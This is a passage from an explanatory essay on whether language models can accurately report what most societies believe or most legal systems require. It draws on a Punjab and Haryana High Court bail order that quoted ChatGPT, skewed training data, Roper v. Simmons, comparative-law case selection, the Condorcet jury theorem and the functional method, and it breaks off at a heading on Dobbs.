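# Can Language Models Report What Most Societies Believe and What Most Legal Systems Require?

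## What it means to say that most societies agree

A consensus claim is a statement that most or all societies, countries or people hold a moral view or have a legal rule. Courts, legislatures and campaigners have long made such claims. People now also ask for them from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs learn from large amounts of text to write a likely continuation of whatever a user types. A judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court, in northern India, consulted ChatGPT for a bail order of 27 March 2023, *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another*. The order reproduces his question and ChatGPT's full answer.

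### The bail order

Justice Anoop Chitkara refused bail to Jaswinder Singh, who was in custody over an attack in Ludhiana that killed one man and left another with ten injuries, including an amputated finger. In four paragraphs headed "Reasoning", the judge cited the evidence of Singh's involvement, two earlier cases of attempted murder, and the cruelty of the assault, which he thought should ordinarily count against release. He turned to ChatGPT only afterwards, under the heading "Post-reasoning", "to further assess the worldwide view", and asked it, "What is the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants assaulted with cruelty?"

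The question did not name a country or include the word "worldwide". ChatGPT's answer began with the caveat that the outcome depends on the circumstances and the law of the jurisdiction. It then explained that, in general, people charged with cruel violence may be considered dangerous or likely to flee, and a judge may refuse bail or set it very high. It ended with the presumption of innocence and the assertion that "all defendants are entitled to bail unless there are compelling reasons to deny it". The answer cited no statute or judgment and named no country.

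Chitkara added that his reference to ChatGPT was "neither an expression of opinion on the merits of the case" nor something for the trial court to consider. He later told reporters that he had not relied on the chatbot to decide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*. He had wondered whether he leaned too heavily on his own "consistent view" of cruelty and bail, which is a respectable reason for looking abroad. A Supreme Court advocate writing for SCC Online was unpersuaded, arguing that the judge had already decided and that the answer neither confirmed his reasoning nor changed his view.

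One could also object that a judge who granted bail and a judge who refused it could each have quoted the answer in support, so Chitkara could not have learned from it that his view was unusual. Its strongest claim, about entitlement, is hard to reconcile even with Indian law, which classes murder as a non-bailable offence, so the accused has no right to release and must ask a court to use its discretion.

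### The parts of a consensus claim

Nobody can judge whether a consensus claim is true without knowing its unit of count. The unit is what "most" is a majority of, which could be states, cultural groups, legal systems or people. An invented world of five countries and 500 million people shows how much the answer depends on the unit.

| Country | Population (millions) | Law on a certain practice | Share of people who think it wrong |
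|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | permits | 60% |
| B | 150 | permits | 30% |
| C | 50 | prohibits | 80% |
| D | 30 | prohibits | 40% |
| E | 20 | prohibits | 90% |

Suppose that states C, D and E prohibit a practice and states A and B allow it. "Most countries prohibit it" is then true. But if C, D and E have 100 million of the five states' 500 million inhabitants, four people in five live where the practice is lawful. The death penalty is a similar case, since most states have abolished it but most people live in states that retain it. And if C, D and E all took their criminal codes from one colonial power, while A and B each developed their own, only one of the three legal traditions prohibits the practice.

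The table's third column gives written law and its fourth gives opinion. The two differ in country A, whose law permits what most of its people condemn. The fourth column adds up to 265 million people, or 53%, who think the practice wrong, so "most people think it wrong" is true even though most people may lawfully do it. If the police in C have not enforced its law for thirty years, only two states in five have a prohibition that people have reason to fear. The table has no figures on what people actually do.

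Bail shows how much legal doctrine and practice can differ. A lawyer could correctly report that a country's doctrine treats release before trial as the norm, even if many people there are jailed while they await trial. Pandit and Zaffar (2026), in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*, report that India holds hundreds of thousands of people who have not been convicted. A "worldwide view on bail" might mean the codes, the leading judgments, the rate at which judges release people, or what the public would like judges to do. Chitkara's order doesn't specify which, though the word "jurisprudence" suggests the judgments.

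"Most" has no fixed threshold. Speakers use it for a bare majority, such as three states in five, for two thirds, and for something close to unanimity. ChatGPT's "in general" does not specify any number. The 53% majority in the example is also fragile, because a six-point error in country A's survey could eliminate it. Any threshold needs a denominator, and "most countries" often means most of the countries somebody looked at, a selection that may be badly skewed.

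The date of a consensus claim matters more than people tend to expect. A small-scale example is the claim that Indian courts let judges consult chatbots. In a 2023 trademark case, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, the Delhi High Court held that chatbot answers cannot be the basis for deciding factual or legal issues. In April 2026, ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) reported that Chitkara's own High Court had told the judges of the district courts below it not to use ChatGPT, Gemini or similar tools for judgments or legal research. The Gujarat High Court had just barred AI from all judicial decision-making. Two months later the Supreme Court published draft regulations that would prohibit the use of AI to reach decisions (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*). An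 answer that was fair in March 2023 would therefore mislead now. Anyone answering today still has to decide whether a draft counts as a rule, and whether an instruction to district judges represents the position of a High Court whose own judges it does not address.

Finally, the claim needs a source so that readers can check the rest of it. The source must exist, and language models sometimes invent them. Pandit and Zaffar describe a judge who resolved a land dispute in Andhra Pradesh by citing four precedents that an AI tool had made up. The Supreme Court called this misconduct. ChatGPT's answer to Chitkara contained no invented sources, but it cited no real ones either, so readers could not check it.

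### How a model comes to make the claim

A model first learns about the world's laws and opinions in pretraining. A training program feeds the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Statements repeated on many pages influence the model more than a statement made once, and the procedure does not adjust for how many countries those pages cover. If ten thousand pages discuss bail in American terms, with bail amounts and flight risk, and three pages discuss detention before trial in Chad, the model will learn the American vocabulary as the ordinary way to talk about bail.

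The amount of text in a language is not proportional to its number of speakers. English's share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. OBDILCI, which counts pages, puts English at 20%, Chinese at 19% and Hindi under 4%. English has made up a much larger share of training text than of the web by either count. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites shares of about 93% for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2. Those models are old, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that the makers of later proprietary models have withheld comparable figures. One multilingual collection described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) holds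 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

A document's language is only a rough guide to where it was written, since people write English in Lagos and Delhi as well as in London. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to sort by region the 30.9 billion web documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections for pretraining. They attribute 1.33 billion English documents to Britain. For Middle Africa, which includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Angola and has about three times Britain's population, they find 20.5 million in English and another 1.6 million in the region's own main languages. These figures are uncertain because the method uses only web addresses, not the text, could place only a quarter of the documents, and produces labels that often disagree with other signs of where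 a page comes from. Britain probably ranks first, ahead of the United States, partly because many American sites have addresses ending in .com, which doesn't identify a country. Still, the gap between Britain and Middle Africa is about sixty to one, so it would remain large even if the counts were off by a wide margin.

Psychologists call the societies at the top of such lists WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They coined the term for the populations that supplied most of their experimental subjects, and it describes the populations that supply most training text about as well.

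Models know less about countries with thin coverage. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions on national population and health statistics for each of Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the British and American questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest models reached 66–79% on the British and American questions, but no model passed 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language. Many of the Nigerian questions come from a single survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than its length suggests.

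The gap also varies by kind of fact. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. Models may therefore be more reliable on whether a country has a well-known law, which is closer to a political fact, than on what percentage of its people approve of that law, which is a statistic.

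Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text, so it may well answer a question with more questions. Instruction tuning, which comes after pretraining, teaches the model to answer requests in the way its developer wants. The developer trains it on sample requests with good replies, and often also on human or automated judgements of which of two replies is better. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly look for improvements in the training that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning very likely produced the style of the answer Chitkara got, with its opening caveat, its "in general" and its balanced close, but a model can learn to write in this careful, lawyerly style without learning any more comparative law.

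The material for this later training is also regionally skewed. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets for American and British variants, mostly in spelling and vocabulary. Of 28.9 million matches, 76% were American, and the share rose to 87% in data on which replies people prefer for safety. Spelling is weak evidence of opinion, since a Nigerian student may write "color", and Nayeem and Rafiei did not measure what the writers believed. Their results do suggest that the examples of a good answer come disproportionately from one country, or from people and programs that use American forms.

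Many chatbots can now also search the web. The system sends a query to a search engine, and the model writes its answer using text copied from some of the results. This can make the answer more current and supply a source that the user can open. It helps less with the other parts of the claim, because search results come from the same uneven web, and a list of countries that ban something depends on a choice of what to count, usually states, and on a definition of a ban. The ChatGPT of March 2023 almost certainly answered the judge from its training alone.

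### Three questions that sound alike

Users can ask a model which view it would endorse, what people in one named society think, or what most societies think. The answers can differ without contradicting each other. A model may answer that parents should not hit their children, that most adults in a certain country see no harm in smacking them, and that most countries still legally allow it at home.

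These answers also need different tests. No survey can show that the first is mistaken, because it is a moral judgement, and people will argue about it as they argue about any other. The second is a named-society estimate, and a researcher can hold it against a survey of that society. The third depends on many answers of the second kind plus a rule for combining them. In symbols, number the societies from 1 to n, let x stand for the fact about each one (1 if it prohibits the practice and 0 if it does not, or the share of its people who object), and let w stand for its weight in the count. The weights add up to 1. The figure behind the consensus claim is then

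w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The written laws in the five-country table give 0.6 when the countries are weighted equally and 0.2 when they are weighted by population. So a model can be right about every country and still mislead about "most" if the user means most people and the answer counts states. It can also get several countries wrong and still report the correct majority by luck. A model may not calculate anything at all, because its training text is full of claims that the whole civilised world agrees, and it can repeat them without having had the figures.

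The first question is most easily confused with the third, because people confuse them too. Someone who says "Everyone knows that's wrong" appears to be reporting what everyone believes, but usually means that it is wrong. If a model's answer about what most societies believe drifts towards the view its developer trained it to give as its own, readers will not be able to tell from the wording.

Chitkara wanted an answer to the third question but didn't type any of the three. He asked what the jurisprudence on bail is, without naming a society or mentioning a majority, and got the kind of default answer a model gives when a question doesn't specify a place. The Punjab and Haryana High Court then presented it as a "broader picture on bail jurisprudence". The answer might describe what many legal systems have in common, or it might describe American practice without naming the country. Its references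 to flight risk and to setting "the bail amount very high" would fit the second reading, but the text alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

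## Which countries are counted

Anyone who reports what the world thinks has studied some countries more closely than others. Lawyers call it cherry-picking when someone cites the countries that support a conclusion and omits those that don't. A researcher can make much the same error unintentionally, through sample selection, when the countries that are easy to include differ from the rest and so skew the total. The justices of the US Supreme Court argued over cherry-picking in *Roper v. Simmons* in 2005, and in the same year a Canadian scholar accused comparative constitutional lawyers of choosing their countries carelessly.

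### World opinion in Roper v. Simmons

Christopher Simmons was sentenced to death in Missouri for a murder he committed at 17. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", bars states from executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied mainly on the laws of American states and on the immaturity of adolescents. It also cited opinion in other countries, which Kennedy said was not binding but gave "respected and significant confirmation" of the result.

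Kennedy concluded that the United States stood alone in still allowing the death penalty for crimes committed under 18. His evidence, in the text of the judgment on FindLaw, was unusually complete. Every country except the United States and Somalia had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which prohibits the practice, and none had entered a reservation to that rule. Since 1990 only seven other countries had executed anyone for a crime committed as a minor: China, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Each had since abolished the practice or publicly disavowed it.

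He went through nearly all countries and named the awkward ones, so he can't fairly be accused of choosing countries to suit his argument. But his term "international opinion" was too broad for his evidence, because a treaty records what a government signed, and its citizens may disagree.

Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent that two other justices joined, challenged the claim on different grounds. He wrote that the majority had examined both the laws and the practices of American states, yet took foreign governments at their word. Kennedy's list of seven countries partly answers this objection because it concerns actual executions. But a public disavowal is weak evidence of practice, and Iran has continued to execute people for crimes they committed as minors. Scalia also suspected that many of the countries that spared juveniles had mandatory death sentences for some crimes. An age limit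 serves a different function there than in a system where a jury can consider the defendant's youth.

Justice Scalia's best-known complaint was that the Court consulted foreign law on some questions and not others. It had not done so for its rule excluding illegally obtained evidence, which he called "distinctively American", or for its strict separation of church and state. It had also not done so for abortion, when the United States was then one of six countries that allowed abortion on demand until the fetus is viable. He called it "sophistry" for judges to rely on other countries' laws only where those laws support a view the judges already hold. He thought the Court had used the children's convention just as selectively. Besides the death penalty, the convention forbids life imprisonment without the possibility of release for people under 18, which was roughly the sentence Missouri's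 highest court had given Simmons in place of death.

The charge of sophistry is a fair criticism of how courts use foreign law, but it doesn't show that Kennedy's count is wrong. A person can accurately report that nearly every country rejects a practice and still mislead by mentioning other countries only when they agree with him. Readers can't detect this from a single claim of consensus, because it doesn't show them the disagreements he left out.

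The justices disagreed on how to count even the fifty American states. Kennedy found that thirty had rejected the death penalty for juveniles, counting twelve with no death penalty and eighteen that set a minimum age of 18. According to The New York Times, Scalia disputed the method of counting as well as the use of foreign law. He would have left out the twelve states with no death penalty, leaving eighteen of thirty-eight, or 47%, which is less than a majority. Both counts are correct, but they answer slightly different questions. Kennedy could argue that a state with no death penalty has plainly rejected executing juveniles, while Scalia could argue that such a state has never had to decide whether 17-year-olds deserve special treatment.

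### The usual suspects

Kennedy could draw on a treaty that almost every state had joined, but scholars who compare constitutions usually work from far fewer countries. The political scientist Ran Hirschl examined this practice in a 2005 article, "The Question of Case Selection in Comparative Constitutional Law", and in his 2014 book, *Comparative Matters*. In the book, he wrote that the field draws its supposedly general lessons almost exclusively from about a dozen liberal democracies. He thought the habit reflected both weak method and a preference for the values that people associate with those countries.

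The United States, Britain, Canada and Germany are at the centre of what Hirschl (2022), in *Comparative Constitutional Design*, called the "platinum club" of frequently studied countries. Scholars often use South Africa, India and Colombia to represent everywhere else. By Hirschl's count, the rest of the Global South, a category he admitted was fuzzy, includes some 150 to 170 countries that scholars rarely examine. Research on newer topics also soon concentrates on a few countries. Hungary and Poland, for example, became the standard cases once scholars took an interest in democratic decline. Hirschl (2024), in *Comparative Constitutional Design*, still listed this narrow selection of countries among the field's unsolved problems.

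His own examples are constitutional provisions that a reader of the usual literature would miss. In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to put rights of nature in its constitution, and by 2022 ten more countries, all in the Global South, had adopted provisions on the environment, climate or future generations. Another 27 constitutions, about one in seven, allow electoral districts to depart from equal numbers of voters so that very dense or very sparse areas get more representation. Of these, 25 are in the Global South. Someone who had studied only the platinum club might well report that constitutions don't allow such departures.

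More statistics would not necessarily broaden the range of countries studied. The Harvard constitutional lawyer Vicki Jackson agreed with Hirschl about the focus on familiar countries but doubted that his field was worse than the rest of legal scholarship. In *Comparative Constitutional Law, Legal Realism, and Empirical Legal Science*, she looked through the titles in twelve volumes of a journal of quantitative legal research. Few foreign countries appeared in them. Several papers covered Britain, Canada and Australia, and several more covered Taiwan and Japan. She read only the titles, so this is only an impression, but it suggests that quantitative legal researchers also favor familiar countries.

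Hirschl's remedy was to choose countries to suit the purpose of the comparison. The abstract of his 2005 article, reproduced in Comparative Law Blog's *Hirschl on Case Selection in Comparative Constitutional Law* (2006), distinguishes four kinds of work called "comparative". Some studies describe one foreign country without comparing it with another. Judges and others look abroad to understand their own system better by analogy and contrast. More ambitious studies describe the same idea, such as equality, in many systems to refine it. The last kind, which Hirschl thought lawyers neglected, tests an explanation of why constitutional systems differ. For this he recommended five rules from the social sciences. The examples below come from Abraham's appraisal of his work, *Ran Hirschl and the Possibility of a More Rigorous Comparative Constitutional Law*.

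| Rule | What the researcher looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar cases | Countries alike in most respects that differ in the outcome | Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, which became democracies at about the same time but whose courts gained different degrees of independence |
| Most different cases | Countries that share little except the suspected cause | Chile and Türkiye, which both had military rule, to explain why judges defer to the executive |
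| Prototypical cases | A typical member of each legal family | The top courts of the United States and France, and the EU's Court of Justice |
| Most difficult cases | The case most likely to refute the theory | The school desegregation ruling *Brown v. Board of Education*, for a theory that courts rarely change society |
| Outlier cases | A case that existing theories cannot explain | Israel, which gained judicial review of laws without a change of regime |

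None of these rules can establish what most countries do. Each helps a researcher find out why something happens, most by choosing countries that are unusual in some useful way. A study of three well-chosen Asian democracies can support an argument about judicial independence, but it can't show what share of the world's courts are independent. If countries as different as Chile, Türkiye and Vietnam all had the same legal rule, that would suggest somewhat more strongly that the rule was widespread, but it wouldn't be enough to establish it.

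A researcher can support the word "most" only with data from every country or from a sample that gives each country a known chance of inclusion. Covering every country is now practical for the texts of constitutions. Hirschl recalled that the philosopher Leibniz imagined in 1667 a "theatre of the legal world" holding the laws of all peoples at all times. He thought that databases had nearly achieved this for constitutional law. Ordinary statutes and court rulings are harder to collect, and even a researcher who has every text must decide when differently worded laws amount to the same rule.

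### What a skewed sample does to the number

Suppose that 78 of the world's 195 states (40%) have a certain rule, including 16 of the 20 states that people write about most (80%). Then 62 of the other 175 states (35%) have it.

| Group | States | States with the rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most discussed | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| All others | 175 | 62 | 35% |
| World | 195 | 78 | 40% |

Someone who carefully reads everything about the 20 countries will wrongly report that most countries have the rule, even though every fact they relied on is correct. Reading more about the same 20 will only make them more confident in that conclusion.

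Bad luck is a poor explanation for an error this large. If someone drew 20 states at random, the chance that 16 or more had the rule would be below one in a thousand. The chance of a false majority, 11 states or more, would still be a little over one in ten. Drawing more states would reduce that risk, but collecting more articles about Germany would not.

A language model's training text could lead to the same mistake even if nobody chose which countries to count. The formula for a consensus claim gives every society a weight, and a model may in effect have learned those weights from how often its training text discusses each country. If the 20 familiar states account for 90% of the passages about this rule, and the passages within each group are divided evenly among its states, then about 76% of all passages describe a country that has the rule. Even if the familiar states supplied only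 a third of the passages, most passages would still describe a country that has it.

Real text seems at least this uneven, given the sixty-to-one gap between Britain and Middle Africa in the web documents that Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted. Legal writing narrows the range of countries further. Even if a developer gathered every article in comparative constitutional law and weighted them equally, the model would still learn mostly about Hirschl's dozen democracies.

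This is an inference from how training works, and it could be wrong for several reasons. The training data may include the true figure, 78 states in 195, and the model may repeat it. The model may have learned each country's law separately and be able to add them up when a user asks. Or instruction tuning may have taught it to avoid the word "most" when its confidence is low. Researchers can check the inference against surveys and legal records. If it is right, default answers should resemble the law and opinion of the much-discussed countries more than a fair count would, and mistakes about other countries should lean in the same direction. If those mistakes are random, uneven coverage has made the model less accurate about those countries without biasing its answers toward the familiar ones.

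The direction of the error also depends on the subject. A rule common in the 20 familiar states will seem more common than it is, while one common elsewhere, such as special representation for remote districts, will seem rarer than it is.

### When countries copy one another

Suppose the count is correct and 78 states have the rule. People usually ask for such a number because they want to know whether so many countries can be wrong. The answer depends partly on whether 78 legislatures each thought about the problem or one did and the other 77 copied its rule.

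In *The Law of Other States*, Sunstein and Posner (2006) defended consulting other jurisdictions by using the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The theorem applies to a group voting on a question with a right answer. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and the members judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

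Take five judges who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, so the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four of the five judges are right. A majority of five mediocre judges is therefore right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

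If the other four judges copy the first, the vote is always unanimous and is right 60% of the time, the same as the first judge alone. With only one copier among the five, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Two are enough to bring it back down to 60%, because they and the first judge always form a majority. An observer can't tell from a vote of three to two, or five to nil, how many judges decided independently.

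Sunstein and Posner set three conditions for applying the theorem to states. Each state must judge from its own information, the states must be relevantly similar, and they must decide independently, without imitating each other. They concluded that the theorem gives qualified support to American state courts that consult one another and raises questions about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law. Scalia's point about mandatory death sentences concerns the similarity condition, since a country where the judge has no choice of sentence has a reason for an age limit that Missouri lacks.

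By the same theorem, if each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. *On Learning from Others* (Posner and Sunstein, 2007), a later reply, warns of systematic bias in other states' courts, among other things. A century ago, polling more of the world's legislatures on whether women should vote on equal terms with men would not have produced a better answer.

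The legal conclusion also depends on the model of probability behind the claim that a state is "more likely than not" right, as Edelman pointed out in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. Suppose every state finds the right answer on six questions in ten and makes the same plausible mistake on the other four. Each state is then right 60% of the time, as in the example, but so is the majority, however many states vote. The calculation fails because the states share the same weakness, even though none copied another.

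States usually fail the independence condition through colonial inheritance or legal borrowing. In the invented world of five countries, the three prohibitions all came from one colonial code, so they reflected a single decision. Americans modelled the Eighth Amendment on a clause in the English Declaration of Rights of 1689 and copied the phrase "cruel and unusual" almost letter for letter. When South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in 1995, it examined case law from two international bodies and ten countries and territories, according to Hirschl's *The Rise of Comparative Constitutional Law* (2008): Botswana, Canada, Germany, Hong Kong, Hungary, India, Jamaica, Tanzania, the United States and Zimbabwe. This is a wide selection by the standards of the platinum club, but eight of the ten had at some time been under British rule.

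Counting those eight as one would be a mistake. Canada and the United States both took their law from England but had long differed on capital punishment. In 1948, long after American law had separated from English law, Britain stopped executing people for crimes committed under 18, so this was a new decision even though the Eighth Amendment's words were English. Courts can also give borrowed or similar words quite different meanings. Hirschl compares Canada's constitutional guarantee of life and liberty with India's, which is worded almost identically. India's Supreme Court has found enforceable rights to subsistence in its guarantee, while Canada's has consistently declined to do so.

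States also adopt rules for reasons that have little to do with whether the rules are right. Hirschl doubted that most of the countries whose constitutions followed Ecuador's acted out of genuine care for the environment, and Cuba framed its climate clause as part of a commitment to "anti-imperialism". Similarly, nearly 200 governments ratified the children's convention cited in *Roper*, many of them presumably without much thought about Article 37, which bans executing juveniles. They could have entered a reservation to that ban, as the United States did to a similar ban in another treaty, so their silence is some evidence of agreement, though weaker evidence than nearly 200 separate debates would provide.

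Copying makes agreement among states weaker evidence, but it doesn't change how many states agree. "Most states prohibit it" is true whether or not the states copied. It would become false only if we counted independent legal traditions instead of states, and there is no agreed list of those traditions. A model that correctly reports 78 states but lets the user assume they made 78 separate judgements has left out information the user needed.

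Websites also copy one another, probably more than legislatures do. If one campaign group counts the countries that ban a practice and a thousand sites repeat its figure, the training text contains a thousand statements that all rest on one count. A model trained on this text may give the figure with great confidence. If the group miscounted, the repetition will have made the error harder to correct.

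### Choosing a few countries on purpose

Many legal questions don't require a survey of all 195 states. A judge who wants to know how a rule limiting bail works in practice can learn a good deal from two countries that have tried it, perhaps the two with the best records or the two most like the judge's own, even if another hundred countries do something else. Hirschl accepted this. He thought a lawyer might be forgiven for citing foreign law selectively to help a client, and that a judge looking for good policy might be encouraged to look at places experimenting with the same problem. He advised teachers who wanted to show students how laws vary to survey a few leading countries. His strict rules applied once a scholar claimed to have found a cause.

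His critics would have allowed selective comparison in even more cases. According to Abraham, Jackson argued that law differs from the search for causes because it has to give grounds of justice. Theunis Roux, another constitutional scholar, defended using foreign examples to improve doctrine without aiming to do social science. Abraham adds that a history of how constitutions spread can be instructive without isolating any variable. These are good objections to requiring every comparative lawyer to use statistics, but they don't justify using selective comparison to support a claim about "most countries", which is statistical even if the rest of the argument isn't.

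A writer who compares only some countries should explain how they were chosen. *Beyond Cherry-Picking* (2011) proposes selection criteria for courts that use foreign law in constitutional cases, and holds that foreign rulings never bind them. Even a short explanation, such as "Germany and Canada, because their constitutions contain a similar clause," helps the reader see what the comparison can support and lets an opponent object that India has a similar clause but interprets it differently.

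The same allowance applies to a language model. Justice Chitkara wanted to know whether his view of cruelty and bail was unusually severe. An answer describing how courts in Kenya, Canada and Brazil treat the question, with a case from each, might have given him an argument he had not considered. It could not have shown him where most of the world stands, but he would have had no reason to think it did.

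## When different laws count as the same rule

The invented count of 78 states in 195 depended on being able to tell whether a state's law contained the rule, which is often the hardest part of counting. Legislatures write in different languages and sort their laws under different headings, and one country may use an insurance fund for what another handles in court. Anyone who counts countries has to decide which of these differences matter, and comparative lawyers have argued for about a century over how to decide.

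### The functional method

The best-known approach is the functional method, which compares how countries deal with the same practical problem instead of comparing laws with the same name. Holl (2025), in *Legal Translation in the Realm of Comparative Law Research*, traces it to a 1924 essay by the German scholar Ernst Rabel. Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz later developed it in what became the standard textbook.

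The researcher first states the problem in words that don't belong to any one legal system, because national legal concepts, as Zweigert and Kötz warned, "obstruct the comparatist's vision". This can be hard to do. *Addressing Methodological Challenges in Comparative Law Research*, by Mousourakis, lists typical questions for a comparison, including one about an heir's liability for the debts of the testator. That question suits France and Germany, where heirs generally take over a dead person's debts along with the property, though they can limit what they owe. In England, an executor or administrator pays the debts out of the estate before the heirs receive anything. A researcher who learned only that English heirs aren't liable might conclude that English creditors go unpaid. The researcher could instead ask who pays a person's debts after death, and out of what, because that question has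 an answer in all three countries.

Next, the researcher looks for whatever handles the problem in each country, however it is classified. Mousourakis also asks how a country compensates people for road accidents. In England, an injured person sues the careless driver, whose insurer normally pays. In New Zealand, an injured person claims from a public insurance scheme without having to prove that anyone was careless. Someone who searched only New Zealand's tort law, the law of civil wrongs, would miss the main source of compensation. Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, says the search should also extend beyond law, but concedes that few comparative lawyers go that far.

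The last step is to compare results, usually by putting the same facts to each system. Michaels compares countries where a buyer becomes the owner as soon as the parties agree with countries where the buyer must first take possession. Suppose a dealer sells a painting, keeps it in the shop, and sells it again to a second buyer, who doesn't know about the first sale and takes the painting home. Michaels finds that both groups of countries settle such cases in remarkably similar ways. Agreement is enough between buyer and seller, but possession decides ownership against outsiders, unless they knew of the first sale. The second buyer would therefore normally keep the painting in either group. A count of countries where "ownership passes by agreement" would separate countries that decide the case alike.

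Lawyers call the relation between such institutions functional equivalence: they differ as law but deal with the same social problem.

### The presumption of similarity

Zweigert and Kötz expected to find equivalents nearly everywhere. Under their presumption of similarity, a researcher should assume that societies face similar needs and reach similar practical results, even by different legal means. A researcher who finds nothing comparable abroad should check whether the question was "purely functional" and search more widely. They made an exception for subjects strongly shaped by moral views, such as much of family law.

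This is good advice for someone who has just failed to find heirs' liability in England, but it is riskier as a way of collecting evidence. A researcher who looks again whenever a country seems different, but stops as soon as it seems similar, will correct mistaken differences and miss mistaken similarities. The count of countries that "share" the rule will therefore tend to be too high. Critics made a related point, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses, not confirm them.

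Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer in Paris, had the deeper objection that rules are only "the outward manifestation of an implicit structure of attitude and reference" (quoted in Lim and Akdemir, 2026, *Same Words, Different Worlds*). On this view, two courts may reach the same result without sharing a rule, because the lawyers in each country understand their rules through their own history and habits of thought. Legrand wanted comparative lawyers to look for difference first.

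The German legal scholar Günter Frankenberg doubted that anyone could state the problem neutrally. In his 1985 article "Critical Comparisons", he argued that comparative lawyers who claim to be neutral still rely on their own culture's ideas about what counts as a problem, and assume that law is the natural way to solve it.

Taken strictly, Legrand's objection is too strong to use when counting laws. It means that no two countries ever share a rule, so even "most countries prohibit murder" would be false. People who ask what most countries prohibit usually want to know what would happen to them under those countries' laws, and a lawyer can often answer that without reconstructing a whole legal culture. Frankenberg's objection is harder to dismiss. Michaels himself points out that a society without capital markets doesn't face the problem of protecting shareholders, and that nobody can be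 sure whether tort law exists to compensate victims, to deter carelessness or to express a society's values.

Michaels defends the method by making a weaker claim for it. He notes that Zweigert wrote after a war fought on the allegation that peoples were insurmountably different, so the presumption was partly an answer to the prejudice of its time. More importantly, he argues that institutions can have "functional equivalence" without "similarity". Tort law and insurance can both compensate accident victims, yet they differ in how well they deter bad driving, how much people go to court, and whether they create work for judges or for insurers. He accepts that this makes the presumption a tautology, because institutions chosen for comparison only if they deal with the same problem must be alike in that one respect.

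This makes the method defensible, but it also limits what a count can show. England and New Zealand have roughly equivalent rules on whether a pedestrian hit by a careless driver gets money, but not on whether the pedestrian can sue the driver or whether a driver who carelessly hits a tree gets money for their own injuries. Beyond such comparisons, there is no further fact about whether they have the same rule on accidents. A consensus claim that doesn't specify the function is therefore incomplete, much like one that doesn't specify the unit of count.

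### The same words for different rules

The laws on ownership of the painting used different words but led to similar results. The opposite error is to treat laws as the same because they use the same words. Lim and Akdemir studied this error in the principles that courts have adopted for their own use of AI, comparing three common-law countries (the United States, Britain and Australia) with China. Official documents on both sides call for transparency and fairness and warn against bias, so anyone who searched the texts could report broad agreement.

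Lim and Akdemir argue that transparency in China mainly lets senior officials see what judges are doing. Faxin 2.0, a system backed by the country's highest court, shows judges similar past cases and the usual range of outcomes. If a judge drafts an award of damages outside that range, the system issues a warning, records it against the judge's account and can send the case to a superior for review. The parties see the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, but not the range or the warning. In the common-law countries, transparency is supposed to let the parties and the public know when someone has used AI and give them reasons they can challenge on appeal.

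The meaning of "bias" differs in a similar way. American and British courts ask whether a tool violates an individual's rights, for example by treating members of a protected group worse. Chinese policy treats biased rulings largely as a threat to social harmony, because they may provoke complaints and unrest. One Chinese remedy is to steer judges towards a database of approved past rulings, which an American lawyer might well call biased because officials have removed politically sensitive cases from it. The two sides agree more about bias in the statistical sense, since neither wants a model whose predictions are systematically wrong.

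In common-law courts, a fair procedure gives each party a real chance to contest the evidence and influence the decision. Chinese courts put more weight on uniformity, so a tool that narrows a judge's discretion can make a trial fairer by their standards but less fair by common-law ones.

Lim and Akdemir chose these countries because they expected a sharp contrast, so their work shows that shared words can hide different rules but not how often this happens. They rely mostly on guidelines, judgments and other scholars' accounts, and they acknowledge that Chinese judges may satisfy the system's checks without following its advice. Their American example also makes the contrast less sharp. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a sentence influenced by COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its maker kept the formula secret.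 Wisconsin and Shanghai match on whether a defendant can inspect how the tool works, since Loomis could not and a defendant in Shanghai cannot. They differ on whether the defendant can find out what the tool recommended, since Loomis could but a party to a case run through Faxin generally cannot.

### Abortion time limits in Dobbs

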